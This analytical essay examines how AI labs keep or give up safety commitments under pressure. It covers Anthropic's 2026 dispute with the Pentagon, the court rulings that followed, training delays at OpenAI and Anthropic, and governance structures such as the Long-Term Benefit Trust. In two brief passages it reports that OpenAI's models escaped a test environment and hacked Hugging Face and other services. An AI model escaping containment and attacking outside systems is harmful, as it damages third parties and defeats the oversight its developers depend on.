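Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its ordinary terms. By January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

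Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and could not see how the military used the model, so it had to trust the department to comply.

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, which would have eroded its safety commitments, but insisted on keeping the bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal decisions, and that the law did not account for how AI would change surveillance. If he was right about the law, a promise to stay within it would have offered little protection against mass surveillance.

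The department objected to letting a supplier decide which lawful military uses to allow. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI services contract. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, later said that Anthropic had expected the department to call it in real time to request an exception. Military commanders would understandably dislike that. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may decline government business, but argues that a vendor with control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations.

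### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop the department, its partners and other agencies from working with it. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits, which would mean treating Claude as essential to national security rather than as a danger to it.

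Amodei replied publicly on February 26 that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. In an ordinary negotiation, the two sides would then have parted and turned to their alternatives.

Instead, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He posted the order more than an hour before the deadline and gave some agencies six months to phase Claude out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

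The government had the power to worsen Anthropic's alternatives to a deal, which bargaining models usually treat as fixed. A company that wants to refuse a demand therefore needs alternatives that the other side can't damage.

### What refusal could have cost

The contract itself was a minor loss. Spread evenly over two years, its $200 million comes to $50 million every six months, or about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The table compares this with the larger threats.

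| What the government could do | What Anthropic would lose | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| End the 2025 agreement | One customer's payments | Up to $200 million over two years |
| Shut Anthropic out of work with federal agencies and defense contractors | Half or more of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients | "Multiple billions of dollars" in 2026, by Anthropic's estimate |
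| Enforce Hegseth's ban literally | Dealings with every company that supplies the military, including Amazon and Google | Much of its computing, and the cloud providers that carry about 48% of its sales |

Even a loss of $3 billion would have been less than a tenth of a year's revenue at the rate of early 2026. Anthropic could have survived that, especially with $30 billion in new investment. It could not easily have survived the ban if it were applied literally, because Amazon and Google both sell cloud services to the military and would have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Having two large suppliers lets Anthropic resist a demand from either one, but it doesn't help if the government threatens both.

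Amazon and Google also had billions invested in Anthropic and good reason to hope the ban would fail. The court's account of the facts mentions worried investors, but no demand from Amazon or Google that Anthropic give way. The formal designation in early March was narrower than Hegseth's post and covered only purchases for national security systems.

Some damage was immediate. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic expressing fear or confusion, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the department canceled its contracts with Anthropic. But the government argued in California that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts, which the judge attributed to her own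 injunction.

Refusing also won Anthropic some support. Retired military officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs on its side. Anthropic competes with those two companies for a small pool of researchers, so it may value their employees' good opinion, although this is hard to weigh against lost sales.

The department needed Anthropic too. Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and on March 4, a day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April the government began discussing how to use Mythos, a new model that Anthropic was offering for cyber defense. The National Security Agency reportedly started using it. Anthropic probably found it easier to hold firm because it had something the government wanted.

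### The deal OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, the day of the blacklisting. Hegseth's January order required the "any lawful use" clause in all such contracts, so OpenAI presumably accepted it. The agreement also reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to employees that day. He accused OpenAI and the department of lying about it.

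Amodei was angry and writing about a competitor, so his description warrants some skepticism. A technical safeguard could even be stronger than Anthropic's limits, because software can block a request whether or not the user intends to honor a contract. But someone has to decide what the software blocks, and if it blocks only unlawful uses, it won't prevent the lawful surveillance that worried Amodei.

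OpenAI also had alternatives. It announced $110 billion in new funding on the same day, so a lack of money doesn't explain why it signed. It may have believed its safeguards were adequate, or cared less about these two uses than Anthropic did. Money and other customers allow a company to refuse a demand, but its leaders must also be willing to refuse.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the department had designated it under two different laws, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). The courts reached opposite conclusions.

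| | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 law on military purchases of sensitive technology | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | On March 26, blocked the designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban | On April 8, refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | On August 27, found the government's actions unlawful | On September 25, upheld the designation by two votes to one |
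| Position in November | Ruling in effect, according to the latest reports | Anthropic's request for a rehearing still pending |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public, violating the company's right to free speech. Officials had also given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Congress had defined a supply-chain risk as the danger of sabotage by an adversary, and the government had little evidence of that. Michael had warned of hidden "backdoors", but Anthropic has no access to its models once the military has installed them. Lin also found that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from dealing with Anthropic. She stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

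The Washington judges gave the department more latitude. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported the majority's view that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk.

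If the Washington ruling stands, a company can lose access to some government work for openly insisting on a limit. Anthropic made this argument when it asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

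The courts affected Anthropic's bargaining position as well as its legal rights. Lin's injunction came 27 days after Trump's order and removed the most dangerous threats. A company with less cash, or one that sold mainly to defense contractors, might have given in before a judge ruled.

Anthropic kept its limits, but this may not have prevented the uses it feared, because the Pentagon could turn to suppliers that accepted the new clause. Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of those uses only to the extent that the military honors its contracts.

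### A refusal and a retreat in the same week

Hegseth delivered his ultimatum in the same week that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development. The company had the same investors, suppliers and cash when it made both decisions, so its overall dependence can't explain why it kept one commitment and gave up the other.

The Pentagon's demand in the court record concerned usage restrictions, which Anthropic's scaling policy did not cover. Weakening the policy's promise to pause would not have given Hegseth anything he had asked for, which counts against the suspicion that Anthropic loosened the policy to appease the Pentagon.

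Competition explains the difference better. Anthropic loses sales when it turns down military work, but it can still build its next model as fast as before. A long pause would let its rivals overtake it. The company also understood the two military limits well because they concerned what Claude could already do. By contrast, it had come to think some of its rules for future models were unworkable.

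The two questions also arose differently, which may have mattered. Hegseth made an open demand with a deadline, so employees, customers and the press would have seen giving in as surrender. Nobody issued an ultimatum about the scaling policy, so Anthropic could present that change as its own judgment. A company may therefore defend a commitment more firmly when an opponent attacks it than when its own managers find it inconvenient.

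Anthropic's refusal fits poorly with the simple dependence argument, which predicts that the terms a powerful partner wants removed are the ones most at risk. The bargaining theory predicts the refusal, because Anthropic had cash and other customers and valued the two limits more than the contract.

### OpenAI's pause in August

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI had never paused any AI development over safety before.

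OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the newest models it intended to release. In this kind of training, a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold on August 18, while smaller runs continued.

OpenAI's own rules required some of this restraint. On August 7 the company determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. Forlini writes that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level. But OpenAI had stopped some research immediately after the attack, which it says did not involve Astra. It also held back because of preliminary evidence that Astra had crossed the threshold, without waiting for proof.

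This is some evidence that scaling policies sometimes constrain companies. OpenAI's statement did not invoke the framework's exception for cases where rivals have weaker safeguards.

But the delay was short. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* (Mink) dates the launch of Astra to a few days before September 6, about a month after OpenAI had flagged the danger. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is little for a company of OpenAI's size. The new monitoring may matter more over time, because it adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports a September delay in training OpenAI's most powerful models, which may have been a further delay or a continuation of the August hold.

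OpenAI needed enormous amounts of capital and had filed for a public share offering. If the need for money always overrode caution, it would not have paused. But its models had just broken into other companies' systems, and it had to convince investors and customers that it was in control. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, reports that lawmakers were also stepping up efforts to pass an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Because OpenAI was under so much pressure to act, the pause is weak evidence of what it would have done without a public failure.

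### Anthropic's delay in November

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would begin pretraining its next model, the initial stage of building it, in January instead of November. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the delay would last at least six weeks and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January. Amodei announced a delay in training, not the pause in releases that some news reports described, though a later start will presumably mean a later release.

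Anthropic wanted the time to make the model harder to steal and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows human intentions and values. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. In his essay, Amodei still called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he thought the field had to slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely.

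Anthropic held back a model nine months after weakening its scaling policy by giving up its promise to pause. The policy does not appear to have required this, even though the company had met its threshold for accelerated research earlier that month.

Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. He put the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months in most cases, so the delay would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of it. At its early 2026 rate, Anthropic spends about $2.2 billion every six weeks on computing for research and future models. The delay probably costs much less than that, because Anthropic can use most of that computing for other work in the meantime.

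Anthropic could afford to wait because its initial public offering, the largest on record, had raised $81 billion, more than enough to cover the purchase and lease obligations due within a year. Its shares began trading on November 19, and it announced the delay 11 days later, so investors in the offering had paid for their shares before they heard about it.

Anthropic still depends on its suppliers after the listing, and it can meet its long-term computing commitments only if its revenue keeps growing for years. A six-week delay doesn't threaten its ability to meet them, but a pause of a year or two might. The November decision is therefore weak evidence about what Anthropic would do if safety required a pause that long.

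### Rising shares and unsatisfied critics

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement and closed at $106.45, which suggests that not all investors wanted a company that never slows down. Some may have thought that a careful company was less likely to suffer a disaster or provoke harsh regulation.

But a single day's trading can't establish that investors rewarded caution. Nolan reports that rumors had spread over the weekend about a major Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption, which could have made the company seem more valuable for reasons unrelated to safety. Investors may also have taken the delay as a sign that its models were extremely powerful. The safest conclusion is that a short delay did not visibly drive investors away.

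Amodei also proposed that companies wait before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. He suggested perhaps 60 to 90 days for the industry, but Anthropic will begin by trying a 14-day wait. The gap fits the competition argument, because Anthropic wants a stricter rule for everyone than it will accept on its own.

Many critics want far more than a 14-day delay. On the day of the listing, over 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters called for a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over safety, spoke to them. Days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Both the protest and the declaration came before Amodei announced the delay.

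Anthropic will decide for itself in January whether it has made enough progress to begin training, although the outside evaluators now working inside the company may disagree.

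## Arrangements that make protective terms harder to renegotiate

Anthropic's cash made it easier for the company to refuse the Pentagon in February 2026 and to delay its next model in November, but its executives could have chosen differently both times. Reserves and alternative partners only allow a company to refuse. Other arrangements limit what its negotiators can concede, or make a concession slower, more expensive or easier for outsiders to see.

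### Raising money before it is needed

A lab that raises money early can keep working through a long impasse, so a funder has less chance to make new money conditional on dropping an old protective term. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's cash at about $131 billion in October 2026. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reported that the company expected to net another $117 billion from its November share offering and a concurrent private sale. Together, these sums are about three and a half times the purchase and lease obligations due within a year, but little more than a quarter of the $900.9 billion total for such obligations. A reserve of that size would last through almost any negotiation, but not through years of falling revenue.

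Money raised early can come with conditions. Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic in April 2026, and Fortune reported that $30 billion of it depended on milestones. Google can tie that part to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic could therefore lose some of the money if a long pause reduced its revenue, even if Google never objected to the pause. The share offering reduced this exposure, because Google bought about $10 billion of stock and its remaining conditional financing fell from $20 billion to $10 billion.

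A lab can also take a partner's money without giving it a veto. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI gave it an approval right that let it block the restructuring. By contrast, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its strategic partners mainly hold Class N shares, which carry the same financial rights as ordinary shares but no votes, except where the law requires them. A partner that also supplies the lab can still refuse to supply it, so nonvoting shares protect the lab's existing terms better than its position in the next negotiation.

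Having several possible funders helps a lab keep its protective terms only if those funders want different things. Suppose each investor has a 20% chance of accepting a rule that might force a pause. If ten investors decide independently, there is an 89% chance that at least one will accept the rule and a 62% chance that at least two will, which is the minimum for them to bid against each other. If all ten rely on the same forecast of what a pause would cost, the chance that at least one will accept may be no better than 20%.

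Anthropic's partners have similar interests. Broadcom supplies it with computing equipment, offers loans to help pay for that equipment, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock in November, as Zinner reports. Amazon and Google also sell it computing and own shares in it. All three would probably lose sales and share value in a long pause, so replacing one with another would not make the pause easier to finance. A funder with different interests, such as a large customer that fears accidents, would add more protection, but few such funders can provide tens of billions of dollars.

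### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Schelling suggested that negotiators who might be talked out of a commitment should involve people who gain nothing from the deal. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an attempt at this. It is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, and they elect their own successors. Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power* that the Trust owns a special share, Class T, which has no economic value but lets the Trust appoint and remove four of the seven directors. Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on general matters through another special share and can elect the other three directors. Selling more stock doesn't reduce that percentage, so a new funder can't buy control.

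Anthropic's deals do not need the Trust's approval. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the Trust as able to stop company decisions, but *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, under the prospectus, the Trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. The Trust would mostly have to act through the directors it appoints. Before the share offering, Anthropic had to notify the Trust in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). This notice presumably gave those directors time to object.

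The Trust has a similarly limited role in changes to the scaling policy. Under the July 2026 version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, propose changes. The board then approves them "in consultation with" the Trust, so a change can pass even if every trustee opposes it. The Trust's vetoes over some risk reports and the choice of outside reviewers come from the policy, so the board could apparently remove them through the same process.

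The same policy requires the Responsible Scaling Officer to check major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with it. This could catch a concession to a partner before anyone signs the contract. But the officer can also propose changing the policy to fit the contract.

The Trust chooses four of the board's seven directors, but its control over one of those seats is limited, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch reporting. If the Trust appoints that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the decision to an employee vote. The Trust therefore has an unrestricted choice over only three seats.

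A vacancy can have the same effect. The Trust had the right to a majority on the board, but one of its seats became empty in May 2026 and was still empty in October, so its appointees held only three of the six occupied seats. Under the charter in force before the offering, the chief executive could break a tie, as loops notes.

The Trust's independence also depends on who the trustees are and what they hope to do next. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the Trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected his decisions as a trustee. But trustees who can move into senior posts at the company have a reason to stay on good terms with management, and a waiting period of a few years would weaken that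 incentive.

### Changing the Trust itself

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would offer little protection if a funder could abolish it. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original design, in which a supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, as a safeguard against the trustees. From November 2025, the charter required either 75% of the founders' voting common stock or 85% of all voting power for such a change, according to Longterm Wiki's *Source Check* (2026). Under the second route, any group with more than 15% of the votes could have blocked the change.

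Anthropic has since amended its charter. In October 2026, loops found nothing in the amended charter that lets stockholders override the Trust, and concluded that any such power must be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust after the company's listing.

If he is right, a supplier or outside investor can't by itself remove the Trust, which is useful protection against a demanding partner. But founders and many employees own a lot of Anthropic stock, so they might profit from a deal the Trust opposed. A funder could bypass the trustees if its terms raised the share price enough to win over the stockholders who can outvote them.

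### Foundations and regulators

Other organizations give the power to a foundation, a separate company or a public official. The table compares these guardians with the Trust.

| Guardian | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Choose four of Anthropic's seven directors, with a possible employee vote on one | Founders and employees can reportedly overrule it together |
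| OpenAI Foundation | Appoint and remove every director of the business, and halt a release through its safety committee | Many of its directors also sit on the business's board |
| Company holding Reuters' special share | Use extra votes to defend principles on independence and bias | Fixed principles may give little guidance on new technical risks |
| Regulator or attorney general | Receive notice of a change, and object or go to court | Officials change, and a government may want the term removed |

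OpenAI's foundation has more power over directors than Anthropic's Trust does. But the foundation also owns shares in the business, so it gains from a concession that raises their value, while the Trust's special share pays nothing. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law quoted by Stokel-Walker, worries that directors who sit on both boards will find it hard not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits." In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board. He attends the business's board meetings only as a non-voting observer, so the foundation has another director with information about the business but no duty to run it.

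Requiring a regulator's consent to change terms works best when the partner is private. California and Delaware could insist on conditions for OpenAI's conversion because neither state was investing in the company. The Pentagon dispute shows the limit of relying on the state, since part of the US government was itself demanding that Anthropic remove its restrictions.

### What the law requires

A company can't waive a legal duty just because a funder wants it to. Public benefit corporation status also helps a little, because it gives directors a legal reason to turn down the highest offer. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), contrasts this with Twitter, whose directors could hardly refuse Elon Musk's high bid even if they doubted he was the right owner. But the status doesn't require directors to refuse such an offer,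 and experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The attorney general can seek civil penalties for breaches, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). This makes it riskier for a company to quietly abandon a publicly promised safeguard at a partner's request.

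The company may still rewrite the framework. It must review it at least once a year and, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, publish an update after a "material modification". California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) gives it 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. That notice comes after the change, so the public can't object before it takes effect. A funder that wants a rule removed can therefore ask the company to change the framework rather than violate it.

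New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, likewise requires companies to publish frameworks but lets them revise those frameworks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the law covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Anthropic earned that amount about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026, so the bad publicity from a fine would probably matter more to the company than the money.

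Laws can also fail to cover important conduct. When OpenAI's models escaped from testing in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, the incident did not trigger SB 53's disclosure rules. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company then asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. A company that wants to keep a safety rule has good reason to make this kind of request, because the law would also bind its rivals and no investor could make its removal a condition of funding.

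### Observers inside the company

An outside observer makes a quiet breach more likely to become public, which gives a company a stronger reason to keep its pledges or revise them openly.

Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, and has proposed requiring them by law. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six people from METR had received such access, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

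OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. If a company is about to release a model or sign a contract, a short delay can make a warning arrive too late to affect the decision.

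The comparison with bank examiners also makes these arrangements look stronger than they are. Bank examiners work for the state, and a bank can't end their access if it dislikes their findings, whereas a company can end a voluntary evaluator's access. This is a good argument for Amodei's legal proposal. Evaluators may also see tests and models but not a draft deal with a funder, so they might learn of a concession only after it has changed how the company works.

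### Redrafting the outside test

In the three-round example, a poor lab gave up its promise of an outside test before each release, because it needed money and could offer the funder little else. The promise might have lasted longer if the contract had worded it like this:

> The lab will not release a model, or use it for automated research, until a laboratory in which neither party owns shares has published its test results. Any change to this clause takes effect 180 days after the lab publishes the new wording, its reasons for the change and the name of whoever requested it. The trustees must sign the change. If the change ends the outside test, the funder must first pay 16 to the trustees, who will spend it on independent testing.

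Removing the test was worth 20 to the funder, and the lab could offer only 5 to keep it. If the funder had to pay 16 to remove the test, it would gain only 4, so it would do better to accept the 5 and keep the test. The lab would then gain 35 from the funding round instead of 10. A payment of 10 would be too small to save the test, because the funder would still gain 10 by removing it, more than the lab's offer of 5. But the mission would receive something in return.

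The lab and the funder could defeat this arrangement by removing the payment before they remove the test, so the trustees need their own right to enforce the clause and to refuse changes to any part of it. Ben & Jerry's merger agreement gave two named people rights of this kind over some of its promises. A fixed payment would become trivial as the lab grew, so a percentage of each new funding round would work better.

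A 180-day wait before a change to the protective terms takes effect gives the lab time to find another funder and employees and customers time to object. But if the funder won't pay until the change takes effect and the lab has only 60 days of cash, the lab runs out of money four months too early. The wait therefore protects only a lab whose reserves last longer than 180 days. Anthropic's scaling policy has no waiting period, since the company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect.

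Publishing the reasons for a change makes it harder to present a concession as a clarification. But a lab can usually find a respectable reason, and readers can't tell from the reason alone whether a partner asked for the change, so the redrafted clause also requires the lab to name whoever requested it. The lab could still leave out an informal hint, but it would have to lie to hide a formal demand.

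Precise wording keeps a protective term from being weakened by disputes over its meaning. The new clause covers automated research inside the lab as well as releases, but "automated research" will cause arguments too. Anthropic had to revise its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize." The July revision clarified that the threshold would not be met if, for example, AI tools doubled the pace of progress but a shortage of computing halved it, because the overall pace would be unchanged.

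### Locking in a mistake

Anthropic would probably object to much of this clause. Its policy now avoids fixed lists of future safeguards because the company found them "overly rigid", and Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, argued that some of the old rules had done harm. A clause that prevents a lab from trading away its safeguards can also prevent it from replacing bad ones.

Suppose a locked test has a 30% chance of preventing a harmful concession, which would avoid a loss of 30, and a 40% chance of becoming outdated, which would cause a loss of 20. The lock then has an expected benefit of 9 and an expected loss of 8, so it is barely worthwhile. If the chance of the test becoming outdated is 60%, the expected loss rises to 12 and the lab would be better off without the lock. Rules about a new technology are probably more likely to become outdated than rules about who owns a testing laboratory.

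The lab could therefore lock in the laboratory's independence and its right to publish, while letting the trustees approve new test methods within days. It could also exempt stricter rules from the 180-day wait. This would avoid many mistakes but make the trustees' judgment more important. Overcautious trustees could block a sensible correction, and trustees who trusted management too much could approve a weak test.

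In an emergency, such as attackers exploiting a flaw in a released model, a lab might need to publish a corrected version before an outsider could test it. An exception for such cases seems reasonable, but it can be widened later. Anthropic's first scaling policy had an exception for extreme emergencies, and about a year later the company extended it to cases where a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.
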